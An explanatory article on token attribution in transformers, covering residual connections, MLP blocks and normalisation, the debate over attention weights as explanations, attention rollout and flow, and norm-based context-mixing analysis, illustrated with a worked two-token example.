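# Explaining transformer predictions through MLP blocks and residual connections, compared with attention-only maps

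## What happens between a transformer's input tokens and its prediction?

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence of inputs into a prediction, such as the next word of a text or the subject of a photograph. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all large language models use it today. An attribution method scores how much each piece of the input contributed to one of the model's predictions. For example, if a model labels a film review negative, the method gives each word in the review a score for its contribution to that label.

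The simplest attribution methods for transformers take their scores from the attention weights, which set how much the calculation at one word draws on each of the others. These weights require almost no extra computation, since the model produces them anyway, and they are easy to draw as a map, but they cover only one step of the calculation. Other methods follow more of it, in particular the residual connections and the MLP blocks, and researchers have worked hard to measure whether this gives better explanations. Understanding that research takes some knowledge of what each part does to the numbers that pass through it.

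### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (Vision transformers split an image into square patches and treat those as tokens.) The language model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector whose entries it learned in training. From then on, it keeps one running vector for each token position, and a stack of layers updates those vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block.

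A block never overwrites the running vector. It computes an output and adds it on, and this addition is the residual connection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the update has two steps, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research:

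h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP block works on h′, so its input includes what attention has just added. After twelve layers, the vector at each position is a sum of 25 terms: one embedding, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. An early term stays in that sum to the end unless a later block adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons in trained models cancel earlier terms in this way.

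### Attention

Only the attention block passes information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and every head goes through the same steps. The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j and divides by the square root of the key's length. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns these scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. In models that predict the next token, position i can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

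headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ Wᵥ Wₒ

Here xⱼ is the head's input at position j, and WᵥWₒ, the value matrix times the output matrix, is the value-output map. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the two halves of this formula are separable. Queries and keys determine which positions a head draws on, while the value-output map determines what the head takes from them and where in the residual stream it ends up. An attention weight of 0.75 describes only the query-key half.

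### The MLP block

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and many papers call the same block the feed-forward network. It is a two-layer network that the model applies to each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write its output as a sum over hidden neurons:

MLP(x) = Σₙ ReLU(x · kₙ) vₙ + b

Neuron n has a vector of input weights kₙ and a vector of output weights vₙ, and b is a constant. The dot product x · kₙ is the neuron's pre-activation. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a neuron either adds a positive multiple of vₙ to the stream or adds nothing. In the 16-layer language model that Geva and colleagues studied, the residual stream was 1,024 numbers wide and each MLP block had 4,096 neurons, of which 10% to 50% were active on a typical input.

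GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses an activation function called GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most competitive models now use SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two dot products after passing one of them through a smooth activation function. All of these are nonlinear, so the output for the sum of two vectors is generally different from the sum of their separate outputs.

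MLP blocks are also large. If the residual stream is d numbers wide, attention has four d-by-d matrices (for queries, keys, values and the output), or 4d² parameters. An MLP block with 4d neurons has 8d², half of them input weights and half output weights, which is why MLP blocks are often said to hold about two thirds of a typical layer's parameters. A block with this many parameters could change a prediction a lot, though the count doesn't measure how much it changes any given one.

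An MLP block works on one position at a time, but it can still change how much each token influences the prediction, because after attention the vector at a position is already a mixture. Suppose that vector is a + b, where a came from one token and b from another. A neuron whose input weights line up with b and are perpendicular to a will respond to b alone, and its output then adds to b's influence on everything that follows. Another neuron might add a vector that cancels most of a. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with five tokens, where the third has the most influence on the mixture before the MLP block and the fifth has the most after it. The paper's measurements show that trained models do shift the mixture in this way.

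### Normalisation and the logit

Real transformers also rescale their vectors as they go, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. The classic operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean m(z) of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s(z), and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry:

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − m(z)) / s(z) + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, uses a simpler version called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

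The position of normalisation in the layer affects attribution. In a post-norm model, such as Google's BERT, normalisation follows each residual addition, so it rescales the whole running sum, including earlier terms, twice per layer. In a pre-norm model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, it acts only on the copy of the stream that goes into a block, so the stream remains a plain sum until a final normalisation after the last layer. The two-step update given earlier omits normalisation and describes pre-norm models more closely than post-norm ones.

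To make a prediction, the model takes the final vector at one position and computes its dot product with a learned vector for each possible answer. A language model has one such learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a classifier has one for every class. Each dot product is a logit, the model's raw score for that answer, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods often explain the logit instead of the probability because the logit is easier to divide into contributions. If the final vector is a sum of block outputs, the logit is the sum of each output's dot product with the answer's vector.

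The last normalisation complicates this a little because its divisor depends on the whole vector. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use a common approach and freeze the divisor, treating it as a constant fixed at its value from the actual forward pass.

### Attribution and how to test it

Chen and colleagues define token attribution as a score for each input position that measures how much its token contributed to a single prediction. Some methods give signed scores, positive for a token that raised the prediction and negative for one that lowered it. One can also score a model's attention heads, MLP blocks or single neurons by how much they contributed.

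Even random scores can be assigned to tokens, so we need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

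Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it. They also want faithfulness to be a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always be wrong on some input, and no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

Researchers usually estimate the degree with a perturbation test, which removes parts of the input in the order of their scores and measures how the output changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out a general form of this test for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They took the regions of an image in the order of a heatmap, replaced the pixels of each 9-by-9 region with random values, and recorded the class score after each of the first hundred replacements.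 If the ranking is good, the score should drop quickly in most-relevant-first order and hold up until late in the process in least-relevant-first order.

Plotting the output against the number of removals gives one curve for each order. Samek and colleagues measure the area between the two curves as an average gap. For an input with L removable parts it is

area = 1/(L+1) × Σₖ [f(k least relevant removed) − f(k most relevant removed)],

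where k runs from 0 to L and f is the model's output. They then average this over a dataset. Take an invented input of three tokens with an output of 6. Suppose that removal from the top of the ranking gives 6, 2, 1, 0 and removal from the bottom gives 6, 5, 4, 0. The gaps are 0, 3, 3 and 0, and the area is 6/4, or 1.5. Reversing the ranking would give −1.5, which is why random rankings average out at zero.

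Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use this area as their faithfulness score for transformers, replacing tokens with a baseline value. Random rankings scored near zero, as they should, with 0.01 on an image classifier and −0.01 for Llama 2 on film reviews. They acknowledge that the test can give the model inputs unlike its training data and that the result depends on the baseline chosen.

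Using both removal orders helps because the ranking from either one alone can depend on how the removed regions are filled. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared three attribution methods on images. When they filled the removed regions with content from other training images, integrated gradients ranked first under the most-relevant-first order and last under the least-relevant-first order. When they used a diffusion model's output instead, it ranked last under the former and first under the latter. Combining the two orders into one measure gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling the regions.

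In recent work, Jantsch and colleagues use a related pair of tests. They replace the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens with zero vectors and look for a large fall in the probability of the correct next token, which they call disruption. In their recovery test, they instead zero the embeddings of all the other tokens, and the probability should stay high.

### A model with two tokens

A model small enough to work through by hand lets the reader compare attribution methods on the same numbers. The example here has two tokens, one layer, one attention head, one ReLU neuron and a two-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalisation or bias terms. The embeddings are x1 = (2, 0) and x2 = (0, 1), and the model predicts from position 2.

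Position 2 gives an attention weight of 0.75 to token 1 and 0.25 to itself, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, about 1.1, between the two scores before the softmax. The value-output map is the identity matrix, so the head changes each token's vector only by weighting it. The neuron has input weights (−1, 2) and output weights (0, 2). The readout vector is (1, 1), and its dot product with the final vector gives the logit.

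| Step at position 2 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.25) |
| Residual addition | (0, 1) + (1.5, 0.25) | (1.5, 1.25) |
| Neuron's pre-activation | −1 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.25 | 1.0 |
| MLP output | ReLU(1.0) × (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Final vector | (1.5, 1.25) + (0, 2) | (1.5, 3.25) |
| Logit | 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 3.25 | 4.75 |

This logit is the sum of contributions from three components. The embedding of token 2, which comes straight through the residual connection, adds 1, the attention output adds 1.75, and the neuron adds 2, for a total of 4.75.

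Splitting the 4.75 between token 1 and token 2 is harder. Token 1 is the only source of the 1.5 in the first entry of the final vector, and that entry raises the logit. But the same 1.5 also enters the neuron with a weight of −1, which lowers the pre-activation from the 2.5 that token 2 alone would produce to 1.0. So token 1 helps the prediction along one path and hinders it along another, and the ReLU acts on the sum of the two tokens' contributions.

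## What do attention maps leave out, and how much does rollout restore?

An attention-only map of the two-token example consists of two numbers, position 2's attention weights on token 1 (0.75) and on itself (0.25). By this measure, token 1 is three times as important as token 2.

We can test each token's effect by replacing its vector with zeros while keeping the attention weights fixed. With token 1 zeroed, the attention output shrinks to (0, 0.25), and the residual addition gives (0, 1.25). The neuron's pre-activation rises from 1.0 to 2.5, its output rises from (0, 2) to (0, 5), and the logit rises by 1.5 to 6.25. With token 2 zeroed instead, the residual stream is (1.5, 0), the neuron switches off, and the logit falls from 4.75 to 1.5. Token 2 therefore raises the logit and token 1, on balance, lowers it, so the attention map ranks them in the wrong order.

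This happens because attention maps leave out four things, one of which is the value vector. A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so the vector's length affects the output as much as the weight does. Token 1's value vector is twice as long as token 2's, so their contributions to the attention output have lengths of 1.5 and 0.25, a ratio of six to one, although the ratio of their attention weights is only three to one. The vector's direction also matters. A long vector perpendicular to the readout vector adds nothing to the logit directly, and one that points away from the readout vector lowers the logit.

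The attention weights also leave out the residual path, through which token 2's embedding adds 1 to the logit, and the MLP block, which in this case changes token 1's effect on the logit from positive to negative.

Finally, the attention weights don't depend on which output is being explained. Suppose the model had a second class with the readout vector (−1, 1). Its logit would be −1.5 + 3.25, or 1.75, and the 1.5 that token 1 puts into the first entry would directly lower that logit. The attention map would still be 0.75 and 0.25 for both classes.

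### The dispute over attention as explanation

An example built by hand can't show how often attention weights mislead in trained networks. Researchers studied that question in 2019, mostly using the BiLSTM, an older recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a small classifier makes the prediction from the average.

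Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, then by gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a tiny change to a word's input, and then by how much the output changed after deleting the word. They compared the attention ranking with the other two using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across seven text classification datasets, the average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. On IMDb film reviews, it was 0.37, and agreement with deletion was about 0.30.

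They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for the most different set of weights that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original, and frequently found one that was almost as different as possible. In one negative film review, the trained network put most of its attention on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave practically the same output.

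One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes, where altering the weights did change the prediction for patients who had the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words decide those cases. Agreement with gradients also rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same classification tasks when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. They attribute this to the BiLSTM mixing information from the whole text into every word's vector, so that a weight on the vector at "waste" applies to more than that word. The same problem applies equally to a transformer, where every position holds a mixture after the first attention block.

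In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter to the model's output, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final classification step. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, neither removal changed the model's decision.

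In a second test, Serrano and Smith removed items from the top of a ranking until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight did better. Of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, ten needed fewer removals with the gradient ranking than with the attention ranking on more than half of the test documents. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's explanation. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are noisy predictors of importance, but they note that the self-attention used in transformers, which they did not test, might behave differently.

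Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and had detached them from the part of the network that computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so unsurprisingly many weightings give the same result. The existence of a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

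Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four tests of their own:

- They forced the attention weights to be uniform and retrained the models. On two news datasets this cost almost nothing, with the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so those datasets can't settle the question. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
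- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the altered weights for that group less impressive.
- They trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as when Jain and Wallace chose them text by text.
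- They used frozen attention weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.

The last result is good evidence that trained attention weights carry information about which words are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a word can be useful to a second network even if it didn't drive the first network's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

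Some of the disagreement was about the choice of task. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, also found that text classifiers hardly need their attention layers, and warned against applying the negative results to tasks such as translation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone aiming to score input tokens faithfully would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, thought the debate was unlikely to end soon.

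The debate over the word "explanation" may never be settled, but the two sides never disagreed much on the narrower question of scoring tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim that raw attention weights rank tokens faithfully, and nobody showed that the weights are arbitrary.

Recent tests on language models gave similar results. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested the last layer's raw attention on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They blanked out words at random, with probabilities set by the scores, while keeping the expected number of remaining words the same for every method. When they favoured keeping high-scoring words, attention preserved the output better than random scores did on both models (0.49 against 0.43, and 0.46 against 0.37). When they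 favoured removing high-scoring words, attention disturbed the output no more than random scores did (0.77 against 0.78, and 0.51 against 0.50). So last-layer attention finds some words that support the prediction, but apparently misses enough others that the model can do without the ones it finds.

### Attention rollout

Attention weights are harder to relate to the input in a transformer than in the BiLSTM experiments, because a transformer has many attention layers. A weight in layer 5 applies to the vectors that enter layer 5, and each of those already combines several tokens. Relating that weight to the input requires tracing the mixing through all the layers below.

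Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this that also takes account of the residual connection. Let V be a matrix with one row for each position, holding the vectors that enter a layer, and let A be the layer's attention matrix, whose row i holds the weights that position i gives to every position. If we ignore the value-output map, attention produces AV, and the residual connection adds V back:

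V + AV = (A + I)V

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for each position keeping its own vector. Each row of A adds up to 1 and so does each row of I, which means that the rows of A + I add up to 2. To turn them back into shares, divide by 2:

R = 0.5A + 0.5I

The half-and-half split is therefore a product of this rescaling. Abnar and Zuidema did not measure how much each path contributes.

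The entry of R in row i and column j is the share that position i takes from position j in one layer. Over two layers, information can travel from input token j to position i through any intermediate position k. The share for one such path is the product of its two steps, and adding up the paths gives the total, which is exactly what matrix multiplication does. For a model with T layers, attention rollout is

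R_T × R_(T−1) × … × R₁

and the attribution for a prediction is the row that belongs to the position it comes from.

In the two-token example, position 1 can attend only to itself, so the first row of A is (1, 0). The second row is (0.75, 0.25). Averaging A with the identity leaves the first row unchanged and makes the second (0.375, 0.625), which are the shares rollout gives to tokens 1 and 2. Token 2 ranks higher, as it did when we removed the tokens. The shares also match the stream after the attention block, which contains 0.75 times x1 plus 1.25 times x2, when those coefficients are divided by 2.

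The match is exact only because the example's value-output map is the identity. Even then, the shares measure how many copies of each vector are in the stream, regardless of the vectors' lengths. Token 1 contributes (1.5, 0) to the stream and token 2 contributes (0, 1.25), so token 1's contribution is longer even though its share is smaller.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, starts from the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that could flow between it and the predicting position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. Finding this amount is known as the maximum flow problem in graph theory. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so attention flow takes the minimum along a path where rollout takes the product. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so one can't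 just add up their minimums.

With a single layer, flow and rollout agree, but they differ when the example has a second layer with the same attention weights. Two routes then connect position 2 at the top to token 1 at the bottom. The route through position 1 has pipes of 0.375 and 1 and carries 0.375. The route through position 2 has pipes of 0.625 and 0.375 and also carries 0.375, so token 1 scores 0.75. Token 2 has only one route, with two pipes of 0.625, so it scores 0.625. The scores add up to more than 1 because flow is computed separately for each token. Rollout gives 0.609 and 0.391 for the same two layers, a wider gap. Flow tends to spread its scores over a group of tokens, while rollout gives sharper maps. Flow is also much slower to compute on long inputs.

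### How well rollout and flow did

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb should be singular because its subject is "key". The model had six layers and eight heads, and it made its prediction from a special classification token added to the input. It was right 96% of the time.

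For each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared each method's ranking of the tokens with the ranking by these changes, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They repeated the comparison with gradients instead of token removal, and ran a smaller gradient test on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews.

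| Average correlation with | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal, layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Token removal, layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, layer 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT, layer 6 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the final layer, rollout raises the correlation with token removal from 0.29 to 0.71, its best result. Raw attention in the first layer does about as well, at 0.69, probably because each position there still holds its own token, so the weights refer to actual words. In layers 2 to 5, the correlation for raw attention never exceeds 0.20. The benefit of rollout on this task is that its map works well in the last layer, so the user doesn't need to know which layer to trust.

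Rollout scores low in layer 1 because it weights attention and the residual connection equally. Mixing in the identity matrix halves the weight of every other token, which leaves their order unchanged, and gives the classification token an extra 0.5. The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come from moving that token to the top of the ranking. Its advantage fades after several layers of multiplication.

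The DistilBERT results are much weaker, with all three correlations with gradients close to zero. The test used only 100 samples, and the correlations varied across them with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 or 0.05 between methods means little. A low correlation doesn't prove that a map is bad, because gradients are themselves an imperfect standard. Still, the one test on a widely used pretrained model gives no reason to expect the gains from the verb task to carry over.

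Flow does slightly better than rollout in the gradient comparisons. Abnar and Zuidema attribute this to rollout's strictness in passing on exact proportions, which rest on so many simplifying assumptions that the exactness does not improve accuracy. They also tested two sentences in which BERT had to fill in "his" or "her". Flow matched the model's choice in both and rollout in one, but two sentences are too few to support a conclusion.

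### The drift toward early tokens

Both of these models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, in which no position attends to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would be biased toward the first tokens in a decoder, and said that users should correct for how many positions each token can attend to before using them.

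In the two-token example, the bias arises because position 1 attends only to itself and so keeps any share it receives, while position 2 gives up part of its share in every layer. If the layers are identical, each one leaves position 2 with 0.625 of its previous share under rollout, and 0.25 without the residual term.

| Number of layers | Token 1 and token 2, rollout | Token 1 and token 2, no residual term |
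|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.609 and 0.391 | 0.9375 and 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.940 and 0.060 | 0.9998 and 0.0002 |
| 12 | 0.996 and 0.004 | 1.0000 and 0.0000 |

The residual term makes a big difference with two layers. But with twelve layers, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, token 1 gets nearly all the weight with or without it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, without a residual term, the product of causal attention matrices converges to the first token exponentially fast as layers are added. The result holds whatever the text is about, under mild conditions on the size of the model's weights. Softmax never gives an allowed position a weight of exactly zero, so a little of every token's share shifts toward the start in each layer. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence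 but doesn't stop it.

With the residual term, one can calculate the drift exactly for the case where each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studies this case as a model of a transformer before training. If attention gets a share λ in each of T layers and the residual path gets 1 − λ, his formula for token j's share in the last of n positions simplifies to

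C(n−1, j−1) × Σₘ (−1)^(m−j) × C(n−j, m−j) × (1 − λ + λ/m)^T

where m runs from j to n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For three tokens, twelve layers and rollout's λ of 0.5, the shares are 0.944, 0.048 and 0.008. The attention weights in this case contain no information about the text whatsoever, yet the map puts 94% of the importance on the first token.

Early tokens often do have a strong influence in real language models, so part of the drift might be genuine. To check how much, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied pretrained decoders with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They used gradients to measure how strongly each position in a text influences the next-token prediction, averaged over many texts. In the typical profile, the beginning and end of the text matter most. They compared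 this profile with those predicted by different versions of rollout, using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance the scores would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn one profile into the other.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance was 0.62 without the residual term and 0.60 with the standard half-and-half split. The standard split therefore restored almost nothing in these models, which had 28 to 80 layers. Measuring the residual share separately in each layer, with the same attention matrices, reduced the distance to 0.09.

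Herasimchyk and colleagues deliberately removed or averaged out most of the effect of content in these average profiles, so we can't judge from them how well rollout ranks the words of a particular text. The profiles do show that the fixed split shifts the scores far toward the start. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove, under conditions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, that any constant share for attention above zero eventually leads to the same collapse onto the first token, only more slowly if the share is small. Later tokens keep some of their influence only if attention's share shrinks quickly enough with depth that its sum over all layers stays finite.

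### What rollout still assumes

The equal split is the assumption with the clearest evidence against it, but rollout also assumes that all heads in a layer matter equally, because Abnar and Zuidema average their attention weights. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on token 1 and 0.1 on token 2, and another does the reverse. The average is 0.5 each, which is reasonable if both heads add vectors of similar size to the residual stream. If the second head adds almost nothing, the true balance is close to the first head's. One can also roll out a single head by multiplying its matrix by the rollout of the layers below, but those layers are still averaged over heads.

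Rollout is also no more class-specific than the attention weights that go into it. Its shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so it can't mark a token as evidence against the prediction. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the sentence has the subject "article" and a later plural noun, "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, and both rollout and flow gave high scores to both nouns. A reader can't tell from the map that "article" calls for a singular verb and "systems" is a distraction. Later methods make the map depend on the class by weighting each attention matrix with the gradient of the chosen output before multiplying the matrices.

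Rollout leaves out the MLP block. The block moves nothing between positions, so it counts as the identity in a matrix of shares between positions, however much it changes the vectors. In the two-token example, rollout gives token 1 a share of 0.375 with or without the neuron. But removing token 1 lowers the logit by 1.5 (from 2.75) without the neuron and raises it by 1.5 with the neuron.

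## How much of each token's vector comes through the residual connection?

We can measure the residual connection's share instead of assuming it is half, as rollout does. Attention's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token, and the residual connection adds one more vector to that sum. We can compute each of these vectors separately and compare their lengths.

### From weights to vector lengths

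Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the formula for a head's output and attach the value-output map to each token separately:

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (x Wᵥ + bᵥ) Wₒ

The bias bᵥ is a learned constant that many models include. Each term αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) is a vector from one token, and the terms add up exactly to the head's output. Token j's score is the length of its term or, if there are several heads, the length of the sum of its terms over the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues call this norm-based analysis, since "norm" is the mathematical word for length.

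In the two-token example, these are the lengths of 1.5 and 0.25 from before.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much this matters in a trained model by running 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT-base, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average. This corrects the attention weight modestly for most words, but by a large amount for a few tokens. One is the separator token that BERT's input contains at the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that heads put a lot of attention on it even though changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The separator's transformed vector tends to be short where its weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it adds little to the output. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). The separator result supports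 an earlier guess that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has no useful information to add.

Attention weights also don't show how BERT reduces the contribution of common words. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06.

Newer models behave similarly. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) shows that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B put much of their attention on the first token but get very little output from it. *CONDUIT* (2026) uses a version of length-weighted attention to choose which stored tokens a vision-language model should recompute.

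### Adding the residual vector and splitting the normalisation

The residual connection adds xᵢ, the vector that position i already had. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) therefore add xᵢ to token i's own term before measuring the length. In the example, token 2's term grows from (0, 0.25) to (0, 1.25). The lengths are now 1.5 for token 1 and 1.25 for token 2, so token 1's term is still longer, but by much less than before.

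BERT then applies LayerNorm to the sum, so the parts have to go through LayerNorm as well. Most of the operation is easy to split. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can subtract the mean and multiply by the scale γ for each part separately. The exception is the standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector, so one has to freeze it. If y is the whole vector and yⱼ the part that comes from token j, then

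LN(y) = Σⱼ g(yⱼ) + β, where g(yⱼ) = γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y)

The shift β belongs to no token, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out of the scores.

This split is exact, but it only describes the forward pass that took place. It doesn't predict what the model would do without a token. Suppose we put the example's vector (1.5, 1.25) through LayerNorm with every entry of γ equal to 1 and β equal to zero. The mean is 1.375, the standard deviation is 0.125, and the output is (1, −1). Token 1's part is (6, −6) and token 2's is (−5, 5). These add up to the output, but each is several times longer than it. If we removed token 1, the standard deviation would change too, and LayerNorm would return (−1, 1) instead of (−5, 5). The effect is extreme here because the vector has only two dimensions, but the limitation applies to any model.

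Pre-norm models such as GPT-2 and Llama don't need this split inside a layer, because their normalisation comes before the head and becomes part of f.

### The context-mixing ratio

With these parts in hand, Kobayashi and colleagues ask how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. They add up the parts from all other tokens, take the length of the total, and compare it with the length of the position's own part:

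rᵢ = ‖others‖ / (‖others‖ + ‖own‖)

This is the context-mixing ratio. In the two-token example it is 1.5/2.75, or 55%, after the residual addition. Averages over the Wikipedia extracts were much lower:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a half-and-half residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
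| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, the actual residual and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In both BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, rollout's equal split gives the other tokens more than twice their measured share. The measured share varied little across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. But it does depend on depth: it is 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large.

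In BERT-base, the ratio for single positions ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. In the middle and later layers, it is 19% to 30% for positions where a mask token hides a word that BERT has to guess, compared with 15% to 20% overall. This makes sense because a masked position has no word of its own to preserve and can only get one from the context.

Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons for attention's small contribution. Attention gives large weights to short vectors, and the value and output matrices shrink a random vector to an estimated 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. But the matrices can't be the general explanation, because by the same estimate they lengthen vectors by 30% in RoBERTa-base, which has an even lower ratio. LayerNorm lowers the ratio a little further. Its divisor is the same for every part at a position, so the change must come from the scale γ and the subtraction of the mean.

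The finding that tokens mostly preserve themselves applies to one layer at a time. If each layer keeps 81.2% of a position's vector and takes 18.8% from elsewhere, the share kept through all twelve layers is 0.812¹², or about 8%. So most of the final vector's content can still come from other tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes the related objection that from the second layer onward, the residual vector is itself a mixture. A position's "own" part is whatever had accumulated there, rather than the word it started with.

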